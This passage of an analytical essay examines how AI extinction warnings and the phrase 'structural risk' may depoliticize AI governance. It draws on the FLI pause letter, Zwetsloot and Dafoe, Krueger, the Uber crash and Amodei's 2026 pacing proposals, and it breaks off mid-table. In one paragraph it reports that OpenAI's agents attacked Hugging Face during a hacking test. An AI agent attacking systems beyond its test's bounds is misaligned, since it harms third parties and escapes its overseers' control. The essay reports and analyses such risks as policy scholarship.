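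The letter also contains much of the apocalyptic material. Its signatories write of "nonhuman minds" that might replace us and of losing "control of our civilization", and their "we" is humanity at large. But they present these dangers as questions about what "we" should do, and two of the questions concern propaganda and the automation of jobs. They then claim that such decisions must not fall to "unelected tech leaders", which is the kind of argument about who should decide that post-political theorists say has vanished.

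The signatories present the enemy as only partly external. They say that nobody, including the makers, can reliably control the new systems, which makes the technology sound as if it has a will of its own. But they also name a social cause, a race between labs. In its *FAQs about FLI's Open Letter Calling for a Pause* (2023), the Future of Life Institute explains that the labs might welcome a pause but feel competitive pressure to go on. A Marxist reader would ask why firms compete in this way at all. Still, governments know how to regulate competition, and Swyngedouw argues that the focus on carbon dioxide hides causes of this kind.

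The letter also has an opponent of sorts. The FAQ says the demand is aimed at "a very small pool of actors", and the letter cites OpenAI's own statement that independent review before training might be important at some point. The signatories answer that this point has come. They also list measures that legislators could adopt or reject: a dedicated regulator, tracking of large computing clusters, marking of synthetic content, auditing, and liability for harm caused by AI.

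Expert management is the one feature that fits the letter better than the statement. The signatories want "AI labs and independent experts" to write shared safety protocols during the pause, and outside experts to audit the results. Parliaments, trade unions and voters have no role in that part of the plan. The signatories had objected to unelected technology executives, but they proposed to bring in unelected specialists who would work partly with the same executives. Pettit might accept this if citizens could challenge the specialists, but the signatories don't say how citizens could do so.

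The letter is clear that alternatives are possible. Its signatories point to technologies that societies have already held back, including human cloning and changes to the human germline. In the FAQ, the institute openly accepts the possibility that "we, and many others, are wrong" about how close human-level AI is. It calls the subject polarizing even among scientists and doesn't expect full consensus. It also says that present harms such as discrimination deserve work and that the two concerns are "not mutually exclusive".

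Some people signed both texts, including the computer scientists Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell. Altman, Hassabis and Amodei signed only the extinction statement, which asked nothing specific of them. This is the best evidence in either document for the post-political argument, because it suggests that the companies' leaders could join the consensus only once it left out the contested question of who must stop doing what. The evidence is limited, because an executive may sincerely fear a technology and also sincerely think a six-month pause is a bad remedy. The pause letter could not compel anyone to act, and in the six months after it was published, no leading lab paused in response and no government imposed a moratorium.

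### What a reading like this can miss

Three of Swyngedouw's features are omissions, and a 22-word sentence omits nearly everything. The invented sentence "Ending child poverty should be a national priority" has a single blameless group of victims, no social cause and no opponent, yet parties fight over child poverty at every election. Short declarations score highly on this test because they are short, so a careful reader has to compare the statement with others of its length or look at what its signatories said elsewhere. A critic may also pick examples that suit the argument, and the comparison here uses one text that fits and one that fits badly. Coding large numbers of texts helps with that problem.

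Close reading also cannot reveal motives. A lobbyist who wanted to keep regulators away from his company and a scientist who wanted as many colleagues as possible to sign would use the same wording. Close reading cannot show what readers believed or whether any decision changed, either. The companies chose which models to train before May 2023 and still did afterwards, so if the statement depoliticized anything, it did so in the discursive sense.

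### Critics of superintelligence talk

Critics who apply this argument to AI therefore need evidence from outside the texts, and they offer some. In the *Noema* essay *The Politics Of Superintelligence*, O'Sullivan, a lecturer in digital humanities at University College Cork, argues that talk of a coming machine far cleverer than people turns questions about corporate accountability, work and bias into puzzles about controlling an imaginary mind. O'Sullivan argues that it also turns executives who warn of catastrophe into guardians whom everyone needs, and thinks this is "neither accidental nor benign".

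O'Sullivan draws his institutional evidence from the United States, Britain and the European Union. President Biden's Executive Order 14110 of 2023 mentioned civil rights and labour, but O'Sullivan finds its strictest duties in the sections on very large models, whose developers had to share technical information with the government. Britain set up a Frontier AI Taskforce, now part of its AI Security Institute, with a mandate that he describes as centred on extreme, hypothetical risks. The European Union devoted part of its AI Act to the systemic risks of general models. The American example is the strongest, since it shows officials attaching stricter obligations to future dangers than to present ones. The European example is the weakest because most of the Act's text concerns uses that already exist, such as software for hiring, credit and policing, and O'Sullivan grants that it attempts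 to regulate present harms.

He also recounts how OpenAI's board dismissed Altman in November 2023 over doubts about his candour. Employees threatened to leave, Microsoft offered to hire them, and Altman returned within days, while most of the directors who had removed him left. O'Sullivan concludes that the rhetoric of saving humanity serves power and that people drop it when it conflicts with profit. That seems a fair reading of the episode, but it weakens his larger argument. If money and staff loyalty could override that rhetoric in under a week, it is hardly the "sophisticated apparatus of power" that he describes elsewhere.

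The rest of his case is about neglected harms. He describes Amazon warehouses where handheld devices set workers' pace, and moderators, many of them in poorer countries, who view images of abuse so that software can learn to filter them. These harms are real, but he doesn't show that legislators would have acted on them if nobody had mentioned extinction. Lawmakers neglected warehouse work for long periods before anyone in government had heard of superintelligence. He also charges that executives call the technology unstoppable, but he attributes the claim that AGI (artificial general intelligence, roughly AI that matches people across most mental work) is coming "whether we like it or not" to executives in general and names none who said it.

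Loi, Müller and Spielkamp (2025) are more careful in *Focus Attention on Accountability for AI*, a position paper for the campaign group AlgorithmWatch. They say they take long-term risks seriously but object to how some people reason about them. One of their charges, the "illusion of neutrality", is close to the post-political thesis. It holds that people hardly disagree about extinction, so a policy that puts it first looks impartial, even though it diverts money and attention from matters they do disagree about.

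They trace part of this to an expected-value calculation. If an action lowers the chance of extinction by d, and N people could live in future if humanity survives, the expected gain is d × N lives. If N is a trillion, lowering the chance by one in a million counts for as much as saving a million people, which outweighs almost any present injustice. Loi and his colleagues object that the calculation treats guesses as if they were measured frequencies and has no place for rights. This is a good objection to longtermism, the view that effects on the far future should dominate our decisions, but it has less force against the statement of May 2023. With eight billion people alive, even a 1% chance of extinction this century means an expected loss of 80 million lives, without counting future generations. One may dispute the 1%, but ranking such a risk with pandemics doesn't require an unusual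 ethical view.

Their other main charge is determinism, that writers assume superintelligence will arrive and let that assumption constrain every other choice. They quote Altman's claim that OpenAI is "confident we know how to build AGI" and an argument by the philosophers William MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse that present trends would have to nearly halt for business to go on as usual. Neither passage quite supports the charge, because predicting that a trend will continue differs from claiming that nobody could stop it. A footnote is further off the mark in citing Eliezer Yudkowsky's 2023 article as a pessimistic kind of determinism, since he calls on the world to shut down advanced AI development in it and so must think a shutdown is possible.

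The charge of determinism fits the optimists better. In *Up/Down Politics and Techno-Human Relations*, Thomas traces a line of futurist thought from the 1970s which held that technology would take people beyond left and right, and he finds its heirs among those who expect superintelligence to solve every problem. On that view, there is no point in arguing about how to share scarce things, because scarcity will end. A promise of paradise can close off choices at least as well as a threat of extinction, even if no one is frightened.

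As evidence of influence, Loi and colleagues cite $336 million that the funder Open Philanthropy has directed to AI safety research, and a fellowship that placed a fellow in 2022 with Senator Martin Heinrich, who then helped lead the Senate's "Insight Forums" on AI. The sum is hard to interpret without a comparable figure for research on present harms. The fellowship shows access to a senator, but the forums' agenda doesn't suggest that extinction crowded out other topics. One of the nine meetings dealt with doomsday scenarios, while others covered work, elections, privacy and copyright. A better criticism of the forums is that the senators held them behind closed doors.

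### Is everything post-political?

Geographers had been arguing about the post-political thesis for years before anyone applied it to AI. McCarthy (2013) responded to it with the example of American reformers of the Progressive Era, around 1900, who tried and failed to take the management of nature out of politics by giving it to scientific administrators. Powerful interests eventually captured the agencies, scientists brought their own politics to work, and people living under the new rules resisted them. McCarthy does agree with Swyngedouw that official discussion of climate policy takes capitalism almost entirely for granted and that this is "tremendously limiting politically". His argument applies to AI because critics of extinction warnings often describe only an attempt to remove politics, which is not evidence that the attempt succeeded.

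Beveridge and Koch (2017), in *The post-political trap?*, object to how post-political theory defines politics. If real politics is "rare, random and radical", as they summarise the theory, then nearly everything a government or a campaign does will count as post-political before anyone has examined it. They call this a prescriptive understanding of politics in their reply to critics, *What is (still) political about the city?* (2017).

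By Rancière's standard, the letter and the statement both belong to the police order, because their signatories are professors, founders and chief executives whose voices already count. Content moderators who demanded a say in how companies train AI would come much closer to Deroin's example. The standard is useful for seeing who gets heard, but it is too blunt to show which warnings narrow the public's choices, because it puts a letter that demands a moratorium in the same category as a statement that demands nothing.

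Defenders of the thesis say that their critics have misread it. According to Davidson and Iveson (2017), in *Presupposing Democracy*, a post-political society may be full of critique and discontent. Swyngedouw (2017), in *Unlocking the mind-trap*, likewise says that post-politicization reorders politics without making it disappear. On this reading, the fact that people still argue doesn't refute the theory. But the theory also becomes harder to refute in general, since a lack of dissent would support it while dissent would not count against it. Mouffe's version is easier to test because she predicts that when parties suppress a conflict, it will return in a more moralistic or more hostile form, which can be checked against elections. Swyngedouw's list is also usable if each feature is treated as a question about a particular text to which the answer may be no.

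### If the danger is real

The Center for AI Safety argues for putting disagreement aside on the grounds that the danger may be real and institutions take time to build. In the Center's release, Hendrycks said that the public was not thinking about pandemics before COVID-19, and he wanted guardrails in place before AI could surprise governments in the same way. People can respond to an urgent danger without first settling their disagreements about larger goals. If advanced AI could kill everyone, quick agreement on that danger is a gain, and a theorist who treats all agreement as suspect cannot recognise when people agree because they have understood the facts.

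A warning can also be true even if it suits the person who gives it. Motive matters somewhat here, because the signatories of the statement offered their names instead of an argument, and a reader who relies on testimony should ask what the witness stands to gain. That reduces the weight of Altman's signature more than that of Geoffrey Hinton, the Turing Award winner who had left Google that month to speak freely about the risks. But whether the systems are dangerous depends on what they can do and whether people can control them, not on the signatories' motives.

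The Montreal Protocol, the treaty to protect the ozone layer, is a useful comparison. In 1986 DuPont, the largest maker of CFCs, came out in favour of international limits on them, and some European officials suspected that American industry hoped to profit from substitutes. Whatever DuPont's motives, CFCs were destroying the ozone layer. Governments signed the treaty in 1987, on scientific advice and with little public disagreement over the goal, so it fits Swyngedouw's description about as closely as a successful policy can. They still disagreed over costs, and China and India stayed out until richer countries agreed in 1990 to set up a fund to help poorer ones pay for the change.

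## What the phrase "structural risk" does in the texts that use it

Zwetsloot and Dafoe (2019) also cite the Montreal Protocol, as evidence that rival governments can control a danger none of them set out to create. Their essay, *Thinking About Risks From AI*, introduced the idea of structural risk to debates about AI.

Swyngedouw complained that warnings of catastrophe hide the social causes of a danger. That complaint does not apply to talk of structural risk, which is about social causes. But such talk is open to another complaint, that describing a harm without a culprit makes it sound as if nobody chose it and nobody can be told to stop causing it.

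### Accidents, misuse and structure

In 2019, people who worked on AI policy mostly sorted AI's dangers into two kinds. *Misuse* is when somebody uses AI for a bad purpose, such as faking a voice to commit fraud. An *accident* is when a system behaves in a way its makers did not intend, such as a self-driving car misreading the road. Zwetsloot and Dafoe argue that both categories direct attention to the last step before the harm, and so to remedies such as ethical guidelines, limits on access and punishment of the guilty. They wanted analysts to look further back, at the *structure* of a situation, meaning the environment people act in and the incentives they face.

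Zwetsloot and Dafoe ask how AI changes the structure within which people and states make decisions, and their main example is nuclear deterrence. Deterrence depends on each side knowing that it could strike back after an attack. If AI helped one state find another's hidden missiles and submarines, the threatened state might escalate first in a crisis. A war could follow in which nobody used an AI weapon and no system malfunctioned. They think monopoly, job losses and loss of privacy could come about in a similar way.

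Zwetsloot and Dafoe also ask how existing structures affect decisions about AI. Their example is a crash in March 2018, when one of Uber's self-driving test cars killed Elaine Herzberg as she crossed a road in Tempe, Arizona. Commentators at first blamed the car's vision. In Zwetsloot and Dafoe's account, investigators then found that the car had detected her early enough to stop, but that engineers had switched off emergency braking because a car that braked too readily would compare badly with its rivals. The engineers also wanted to impress a new chief executive, who was reportedly thinking of closing their unit. On this account, career and market pressures helped cause what had looked like a technical accident.

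Their historical example is the railway. In 1914 European armies relied on interlocking train schedules, which made mobilization fast and all-or-nothing. According to a well-known interpretation, this helped push governments that thought they were defending themselves into a general war. Zwetsloot and Dafoe note that scholars still dispute how much the railways mattered, but they use the case to show that a technology can do great harm while working as intended.

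The railway example is more political than they make it. On 1 August 1914 Kaiser Wilhelm II briefly believed that France might stay out of the war and told his chief of staff, Helmuth von Moltke, to send the whole army east against Russia. Moltke replied that nobody could improvise the movement of a million men. Hermann von Staab, a railway officer on the German general staff, later published a book arguing that the trains could have been redirected. Whether or not Staab was right, German officers had written the timetable, and Moltke presented it to the Kaiser as a necessity. This is discursive depoliticization, and an account that focuses on the railways can easily repeat it.

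### The avalanche and the legislature

Zwetsloot and Dafoe come closest to denying choice when they distinguish structure from agency. People who blame a criminal or a careless engineer assume that the danger would have been much smaller if that person had acted differently. Zwetsloot and Dafoe assume that in many situations the risk would have stayed about the same. They compare this to an avalanche, where it may be more useful to ask why the slope became so steep than what triggered the slide.

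An invented example shows when their assumption holds. Suppose five companies each run a 2% chance of causing a disaster. The chance that at least one does is 1 − 0.98⁵, or about 9.6%. If one company quits and the others carry on as before, the chance falls to 7.8%. But if the remaining four take over its customers and investors, and each then runs a 2.5% chance, the total is back at 9.6%. If all five stay in business and a law halves each company's original 2% risk, the total falls to 4.9%.

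So the assumption can be true of any one competitor but false of the legislature, which is also an agent. Zwetsloot and Dafoe don't spell this out, and a reader who misses it might conclude that nobody can do much. The avalanche comparison makes that mistake easier to make, since no one decides how steep a mountain is. But avalanche deaths also depend partly on public decisions. In February 1999 an avalanche killed 31 people in the Austrian village of Galtür, some of them in buildings that the official hazard map had placed in a safe zone. The authorities later redrew the map and built barriers.

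The Uber crash is an awkward example of the assumption. If the car could have stopped in time with its emergency braking on, one different decision by a few engineers would have saved Herzberg. The assumption could still hold for the general level of risk, even if it fails for this death, since other engineers under the same pressure might have taken a similar gamble. That is plausible, but Zwetsloot and Dafoe give no evidence from other companies.

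The rest of their essay is much more political than the avalanche comparison suggests. They write that reducing the risk requires changing the pressures, and that within countries, legislatures, agencies and courts often do this by making regulations and setting legal liability. Firms accept such rules, "even if begrudgingly". Between countries the problem is harder, because no authority stands above them. Zwetsloot and Dafoe quote Bob Work, a former American deputy defense secretary, who thought the United States would adopt autonomous weapons only if its adversaries did so and gained an advantage from their speed. They conclude that safety is "not just a technical challenge but also a political one".

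Their account of politics is rather simple, though. They say the biggest obstacle to regulation tends to be regulators' lack of resources and competence, and they don't discuss companies that lobby against rules or politicians who prefer not to make them. A politician's preference mattered a good deal in Arizona. Uber moved its test cars there in December 2016 after California insisted on a permit, and Governor Doug Ducey welcomed them with a promise of "wide open roads".

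Zwetsloot and Dafoe want social scientists and historians to join the engineers and ethicists who already discuss AI policy. They don't mention voters, trade unions or the relatives of people harmed by the technology. They hope leaders will come to see structural risks as collective risks, where everyone gains from cooperation. That description fits nuclear war well but not monopoly, because a company that gains market power would lose from the remedy.

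### How a perspective became a category

In *Clarifications about structural risk from AI* (2022), Sam Clarke and Jess Whittlestone treat structure as a perspective one can take on any risk, including accidents and misuse, so on their view it makes no sense to ask what share of AI risk is structural. They define structural factors as incentives that make even competent, well-meaning people more likely to do harm. The definition therefore still includes people, as actors who respond to incentives.

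Clarke and Whittlestone's version of the avalanche analogy differs slightly from the original. They would look at the steepness of hiking trails, because so many walkers could set off an avalanche that nobody could stop them all. Someone decides where a trail goes, so this change brings a decision-maker back into the analogy, probably unintentionally.

They describe the Uber engineers as having made a "decision to trade off safety for performance", but also attribute the crash partly to incompetence. A commenter objected that the engineers must have realised the car would be less safe and had put looking good first, perhaps because they feared for their jobs. Clarke largely agreed, and by then he thought the main point was that harm can come from malice, incompetence or incentives, often in combination.

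Others have used the phrase as a category anyway. *Risk management in the Artificial Intelligence Act* (2022), an article about the European Union's AI law, lists structural risks alongside accident and misuse risks among those that organisations need to manage. It is odd to give an organisation this task if its own conduct hardly changes the risk, although here a law backs the duty. The *International AI Safety Report*, which scientists write for governments, has a comparable heading, "systemic risks".

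Kyle Kilian's *Beyond Accidents and Misuse* (2024) gives the most elaborate account of structural risk. It sorts structural risks into three categories, and the people involved are easier to identify in some categories than in others.

| Kilian's category | Meaning | Main example | Who acts in the example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Antecedent structural causes | Existing norms or pressures make AI more dangerous | Developers' custom of publishing their models openly | Yann LeCun, then of Meta, argues for open release, and Anthropic limits access |
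| Antecedent AI system causes | AI changes society in ways that create danger | Social media algorithms that push users towards extreme views | Mostly the algorithm, which Russia and the firm Cambridge Analytica exploit; the platforms' owners go unnamed |
| Deleterious feedback loops | Each reaction makes the next one worse | The race between AI companies and between the United States and China | States and companies, which react to one another |

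The third category shows most clearly how a decision can disappear from an account. Kilian writes that the CHIPS Act was designed to keep advanced semiconductors out of Chinese markets, and that it set off a black market and sped up China's own chip-making. Congress passed the CHIPS Act in 2022 mainly to subsidize American factories, and the Commerce Department imposed the export controls separately that October. The difference hardly matters in a story about two powers provoking each other, but anyone who wants to change the policy needs to know which body made it.

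Kilian's diagnosis is political in places. He warns that governments are coming to depend on a few technology companies, which he calls "a subtle form of state capture", and that journalists and legislators can't easily examine military AI. His remedies are mainly for officials: an index of structural risk, computer simulations and war games. In the abstract of the first version, he says he wants to prepare "policymakers and national security officials". One part of the index would score the growth of "beneficial" AI policy from 1 to 100, with subject-matter experts helping to turn qualitative judgments into numbers. But people disagree about which policies are beneficial, and the score would hide that disagreement.

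However, he doesn't treat the future as settled. He takes a side in an open argument, preferring pauses at chosen milestones to the complete pause that the Future of Life Institute demanded in its letter.

*The Normalization of Deviance in AI Development* (2026) goes furthest towards removing responsibility in its wording. It argues that AI organisations may be "structurally predisposed" to drift towards failure, "not through negligence or malice". The term "normalization of deviance" comes from the sociologist Diane Vaughan, who studied the 1986 loss of the space shuttle Challenger and found that NASA had gradually come to accept damage to the booster seals as normal. The night before the launch, engineers at the booster manufacturer advised against it, and their managers overruled them. Vaughan's theory explains why launching seemed reasonable to the managers, but they still had a choice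 that night.

### Krueger and Shah

David Krueger, a machine-learning researcher, thinks the word "structural" makes responsibility easier to see. In his January 2023 post *Why I hate the “accident vs. misuse” AI x-risk dichotomy* ("x-risk" is short for existential risk, which includes human extinction), he argues that most existential risk from AI is structural, "like climate change". He expects companies to deploy AI recklessly and negligently unless regulation stops them, as he thinks they do with any technology whose harms fall on others. In his view, calling the result an accident would absolve people who should have known better, and calling it misuse would wrongly suggest a villain who wanted to destroy the world. He thinks most people are only somewhat selfish and will accept some risk to everyone for a large personal gain.

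Rohin Shah, a safety researcher at Google DeepMind, wrote in a comment that people call the crashes of Boeing's 737 MAX accidents and still blame Boeing. To him, it was "structural" that suggested "there was no specific person or organization that was in the wrong". He agreed that "accident" can convey blamelessness where nobody is deploying a product. Krueger called this a good point but still thought that "structural" often describes reality better. He seems to have worried that without the word, people would simply tell developers to be more careful and overlook the incentives that push them to be less so.

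Shah and Krueger know the subject equally well but draw opposite implications from the word "accident", so the word doesn't affect every reader the same way. Their impressions in a comment thread don't establish which reading is more common. Another commenter remarked that the line between accident and negligence is "always a bit political", and that readers would see any replacement for "accident" as an attempt to say that particular organisations are imposing a risk on everyone.

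Krueger did recommend keeping some politics out. When a commenter raised the possibility that developers might do "unsavory things" with an obedient AI, he replied that the discussion should stay on human extinction, because the other subject "easily becomes too political, making coordination harder". Of these writers, he comes closest to proposing deliberate depoliticization, and he would do it by narrowing the subject, whatever the risk is called. Yet he wanted less argument about ends so that people could agree on a drastic choice. He told another commenter that, with effective coordination, people could forgo dangerous technologies more or less indefinitely.

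### One crash in three versions

The Uber crash is a good test because a truthful description of it can have no agent, a collective agent or a named agent.

| Version | Policies it brings to mind |
|---|---|
| Competitive pressure in the self-driving industry produced a trade-off between safety and smooth driving, and a pedestrian died. | One braking standard for all test cars; legal liability that makes unsafe testing expensive; or nothing, if competition always has costs |
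| Uber tested cars on public roads with emergency braking switched off, and one of them killed a pedestrian. | Suspending Uber's permission to test; fines and damages; outside checks on how the company manages safety |
| Rafaela Vasquez, whom Uber paid to watch the road, was looking at her phone when the car struck Elaine Herzberg. | Prosecution; better training; cameras to check that operators are watching |

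The agentless version is in the active voice, so a ban on the passive would not exclude it. Abstract nouns, "pressure" and "trade-off", take the place of people. It is also the only version that makes a reader think about Uber's competitors, and a rule that binds them all is probably the best protection for the next pedestrian. But the sentence doesn't identify who could make such a rule, so it can also lead to resignation.

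Arizona's authorities acted on the other two versions. Ducey suspended Uber's testing eight days after the crash. In 2019 prosecutors found no basis for criminal charges against the company. In 2020 prosecutors charged Vasquez with negligent homicide, and in 2023 she pleaded guilty to endangerment and received probation. Naming an agent made someone answer for the death, but that person had the least control over how the car braked. Structural language helps counter this kind of scapegoating.

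Whom a text names matters as much as whether it names anyone. Zwetsloot and Dafoe's account points to the engineers and to Dara Khosrowshahi, the chief executive they hoped to impress. Focusing on the engineers might lead to legal protection for staff who refuse to disable a safety feature, while focusing on Khosrowshahi might lead to personal liability for company heads. Focusing on Ducey would leave the remedy to Arizona's voters, who re-elected him that November.

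The National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates serious crashes in the United States, identified causes at all of these levels in its November 2019 findings. It found that Vasquez's inattention was the probable cause, and that Uber's poor safety culture and Arizona's weak oversight had contributed. It also asked the federal road-safety regulator to require safety assessments, which were then voluntary, from any company testing on public roads. An account can therefore include structural, organisational and individual causes and still end in a demand that a particular public body could accept or refuse.

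### Responsibility without a culprit

The political philosopher Iris Marion Young thought that harms without a culprit create a political responsibility. In *Responsibility for Justice* (2011), she describes Sandy, an invented single mother who has to leave her flat because a developer has bought the building. Rents near her job are too high, so she buys a car to live further away, and then can't afford the deposit of three months' rent on the flat she finds. The landlords and letting agents follow the rules and pursue ordinary aims, but the combined result is that people in Sandy's position risk homelessness while others do well. Young called this structural injustice.

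Young kept the model of a court, which isolates a wrongdoer and assigns guilt, for cases that have a wrongdoer. For structural injustice she proposed a "social connection model", in which everyone whose actions contribute to the process that produces the injustice shares responsibility for changing it. They can meet that responsibility only by organising with others. How much a person should do depends on their power, their privilege, their interest in change and their ability to act collectively.

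Young agrees with Zwetsloot and Dafoe that correcting one person's conduct often isn't enough, but they mean different things by structure. Zwetsloot and Dafoe's resembles a game in which the players could all do better by coordinating. Young's contains social positions, and some people gain from arrangements that leave others exposed. Applying her approach to Tempe would mean asking who benefited from fast testing on public roads (the company, its investors, a governor who wanted new industry) and who bore the danger (people crossing the street), which is a political question even if nobody is guilty.

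Young also described the excuses people use to avoid responsibility. One is reification, treating the products of human action as if they were forces of nature. Moltke's reply about the trains is a good example, and so is the avalanche if a reader takes it literally.

Martha Nussbaum, the philosopher who wrote the foreword to Young's book, objected that its forward-looking responsibility lets people off too easily, because someone who has a duty to help change something and does nothing for ten years deserves blame for those years. The objection has some force for AI, where an office worker who uses a chatbot and the head of the company that trained it would both share responsibility under Young's model. Young could answer that the executive has far more power and so a far larger duty. Krueger's negligent developers would still fall under the liability model, because Young kept that model.

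### Amodei's argument for slowing down

In 2026 the leaders and staff of AI companies began to use structural arguments themselves. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) describes laboratories that each have reason to race whatever the others do, even if all would be safer going slower. Leo Gao, a researcher at OpenAI, compared the coming acceleration of AI to "a runaway nuclear chain reaction", a more violent natural image than the avalanche, but still concluded that "we must coordinate to slow down". Sam Altman spoke of giving society time "to harden" around new capabilities. His metaphor leaves society less to decide, since a material that hardens only adapts to what someone else has made.

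Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, made the argument at length in September. Two things had convinced him. One was that AI had been advancing much faster since about the summer, mainly because of its growing ability to build the next generation of AI. The other was an incident in July, when OpenAI's agents, during a test of their hacking ability, attacked Hugging Face, a platform on which developers share AI models. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, warns readers against dismissing the attack as "the failure of one company", since similar but less severe incidents had happened across the industry, including at Anthropic. He writes that commercial incentives can produce a race to the bottom, and that companies must slow the rate at which they improve their models. He proposes three steps:

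1. Each leading company gives outside evaluators the kind of access its employees have. Anthropic committed itself to this step alone.
2. Companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and on limits to the pace of development, with government support where the law makes such agreements difficult.
3. Democratic governments seek coordination with authoritarian ones.

On Shah's reading of the word "structural", the argument takes attention off OpenAI, which ran the test. But Amodei uses the point to extend duties to everyone, including his own company. The American Conservative's *Dario Amodei's AI Cartel* quotes a later passage in which he calls regulation of all the leading American companies the most effective method, because it covers "even those who are unwilling to cooperate voluntarily". He thus turns the calculation about the five companies into a demand on government. Amodei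 also writes that society "must have a say" and that slower progress would leave more time for public deliberation.

He calls the second step "Democratic Coordination", but "democratic" describes only the countries where the companies are based. In his summary of the step, the companies do the coordinating and governments support them. Dave Karpf, a critic of technology executives' manifestos, noticed this problem immediately. His *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (2026) accepts the account of a race to the bottom and asks whether the industry should be allowed to police itself. He adds that Anthropic was winning the race and preparing to sell shares to the public. Hanley and Rao (2026), in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, call the industry's request for an exemption from antitrust law a ruse, and The American Conservative predicts a cartel that would shut out new companies. These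 critics have different politics, but they all question who should make the decision and who would gain from it.

Amodei treats some parts of the structure as changeable and others as fixed. He argues that if careful companies did not build AI, people would lose its benefits or the technology would end up with authoritarian powers. The same reasoning about rivals that supports a common speed limit therefore also supports building. It can also excuse a company from slowing down alone. Lawfare, a website on law and national security, quotes a market leader that expects to slow down or pause if its rivals verifiably do the same. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, a sequel dated November, Amodei (2026) rejects the idea that building AI is like rolling "grim cosmic dice" and says the risks depend on choices. But he also calls pausing "both infeasible and undesirable". He treats the pace as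 open to argument and argues for laws to control it, but presents stopping as barely an option.

His position is coherent if American law can bind American companies and nothing can bind China. The New Indian Express' *Who gets to set AI's speed?* questions whether China's conduct is that fixed. The column draws on a model by researchers at KU Leuven and the Future of Life Institute, in which two rivals decide whether to race based on the gap between them, the size of the winner's advantage, the harm from losing control of AI, and uncertainty about whether the prize exists. Depending on these factors, both may pause, both may race, both may want to pause but distrust each other, or the leader may pause while the laggard races.

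The columnist thinks Amodei assumes the last case and relies on export controls to prevent it. In the model, as the column reports it, the laggard stops sprinting when it comes to see catastrophe as worse, and a chip shortage doesn't change how it sees catastrophe. The size of the prize is also partly a matter of belief, so when Donald Trump says "Whoever wins AI, wins", he makes an agreement less likely. Politicians can therefore change some of the incentives in a race by changing what they say, including to each other.

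### The three questions, put to the phrase

Using the phrase "structural risk" doesn't move a decision from one part of Hay's map to another, and none of these writers reports that a decision has moved. Companies now mostly decide which AI systems to train and test, and most of the proposals would move those decisions up the map. Zwetsloot and Dafoe look to legislatures, agencies and courts, while Amodei looks to evaluators, industry agreements and regulation. The industry agreements might not have this effect, because rival companies would share decisions that each now makes alone, and the public might gain no more control over them.

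People outside the field have contested Amodei's proposal. The dispute over the phrase "structural risk" has been much smaller, and took place largely on specialist forums among people who already thought AI might cause a catastrophe.

The phrase "structural risk" leaves open whether alternatives are possible, and the surrounding sentences settle that. Calling a risk structural avoids naming a culprit. Some writers then name a body that could change the structure, while others add more abstract nouns, so that dynamics drive pressures and pressures drive outcomes. A reader can tell the two apart by trying to restate the structure as a rule. "Pressure to deploy early" becomes "no law requires a test before release, and the legislature could pass one". Zwetsloot and Dafoe give enough detail to do this, as does Krueger when he names the absence of regulation. Kilian does so only in places. The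 claim that organisations drift towards failure without negligence does not give enough detail, and it also discourages readers from looking for a manager who could have said no.

Judged on wording alone, some sentences in these texts are open to the charge of discursive depoliticization, but the phrase "structural risk" is not. A more common fault in the AI texts is paying little attention to who gains from the existing structure. Young made that question central, and The American Conservative, whose politics were far from hers, puts the same question ("Cui bono?") to Amodei.

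## What discourse studies of AI texts have found

Discourse analysts choose a set of texts and ask the same questions of each, which leaves them less room than a close reader has to pick convenient examples. Researchers have done this several times for writing about AI, and often report that the writers treat the future as already decided.

### Thirty-one texts by tech commentators

Garibay-Petersen, Lorimer and Menzat (2025), in *Creating certainty where there is none*, analysed 31 English-language texts, mainly from the year after OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022. The texts' writers included computer scientists, investors, economists and journalists whom others in the debate were quoting. The researchers labelled 13 texts enthusiastic, 10 "catastrophist" (deeply negative about AI's future), 3 mixed and 5 critical of both camps. They looked for recurring themes, checked the claims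 against AI research, and asked how each theme affected democratic choice.

Discourse studies of AI texts have found four themes. Writers compare human and machine intelligence as if both lay on one scale, and speak of AI's effects on "humanity". They describe AI as an agent. They take a particular kind of economy for granted, with enthusiasts favouring free competition and catastrophists favouring rules aimed mainly at existential threats. They also describe change as fast, linear and heading towards a single end.

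The "humanity" theme repeats Swyngedouw's complaint about a single victim, but Garibay-Petersen and colleagues add that it matters because people organise politically as members of a group with a shared interest. Badly paid workers who label data for AI companies could form a union, for example, which humanity as a whole could not do.

Their argument about agency starts with responsibility. If a company uses software that rejects a woman's job application and everyone says "the AI rejected her", she has nobody to appeal to. They quote the political theorist Lucia Rafanelli, who points out that the applicant is still subject to the power of those who wrote the code and those who decided to use it. Talk of AI as an agent also leaves people only a reactive role, in which they adapt to the technology or reduce its harms. Sam Altman told the US Senate in 2023 that "government and industry together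 can manage the risks". That gives people some control, but only over the risks of a technology whose development he takes as given.

The argument about timing is similar. A writer who confidently predicts human-level AI within a few years implies that only one future is possible. The short deadline makes elections, consultations and parliamentary debates look too slow, and only the people already building the systems seem able to act in time. Decisions that citizens might have made pass to companies and perhaps to cooperative officials.

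Both arguments describe real risks of wording, but they also apply to some sentences that don't mislead. The researchers' examples of AI as an agent include the pause letter's sentence about an "out-of-control race", but in that sentence the labs are racing. It can also be accurate to say that a system acted. OpenAI's agents did attack Hugging Face, and a reporter can say so and add that OpenAI was running the test.

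Urgency doesn't always close debate, since legislators who think a problem is decades away have little reason to discuss it. The researchers also object that short timelines lack a technical basis. They rely largely on the weaknesses of GPT-4 and its contemporaries, such as poor arithmetic, and later models have made much of that evidence out of date. Their political argument doesn't depend on this evidence, because even a correct forecast of what AI will be able to do doesn't settle who may use it and for what.

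One discourse study concludes that writers politicize AI by drawing more attention to it and increasing division over it, but also "arrest political engagement with it". Wood's immigration example similarly involves a loud debate over few options.

### Three manifestos

*The Stories We Govern By* (Oldenburg and Papyshev, 2025) compares a much smaller sample in more detail. It uses one text for each of three "sociotechnical imaginaries", the scholar Sheila Jasanoff's term for shared visions of the future that people expect science and technology to bring about. The text representing existential risk is from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that warns of extinction. The investor Marc Andreessen's text represents accelerationism, the view that AI development should go as fast as possible. The text representing critical scholarship is from the Distributed AI Research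 Institute (DAIR), which studies present harms.

| Dimension | MIRI, *The Problem* (2025) | Andreessen, *The Techno-Optimist Manifesto* (2023) | DAIR, *Research Philosophy* (2022) |
|---|---|---|---|
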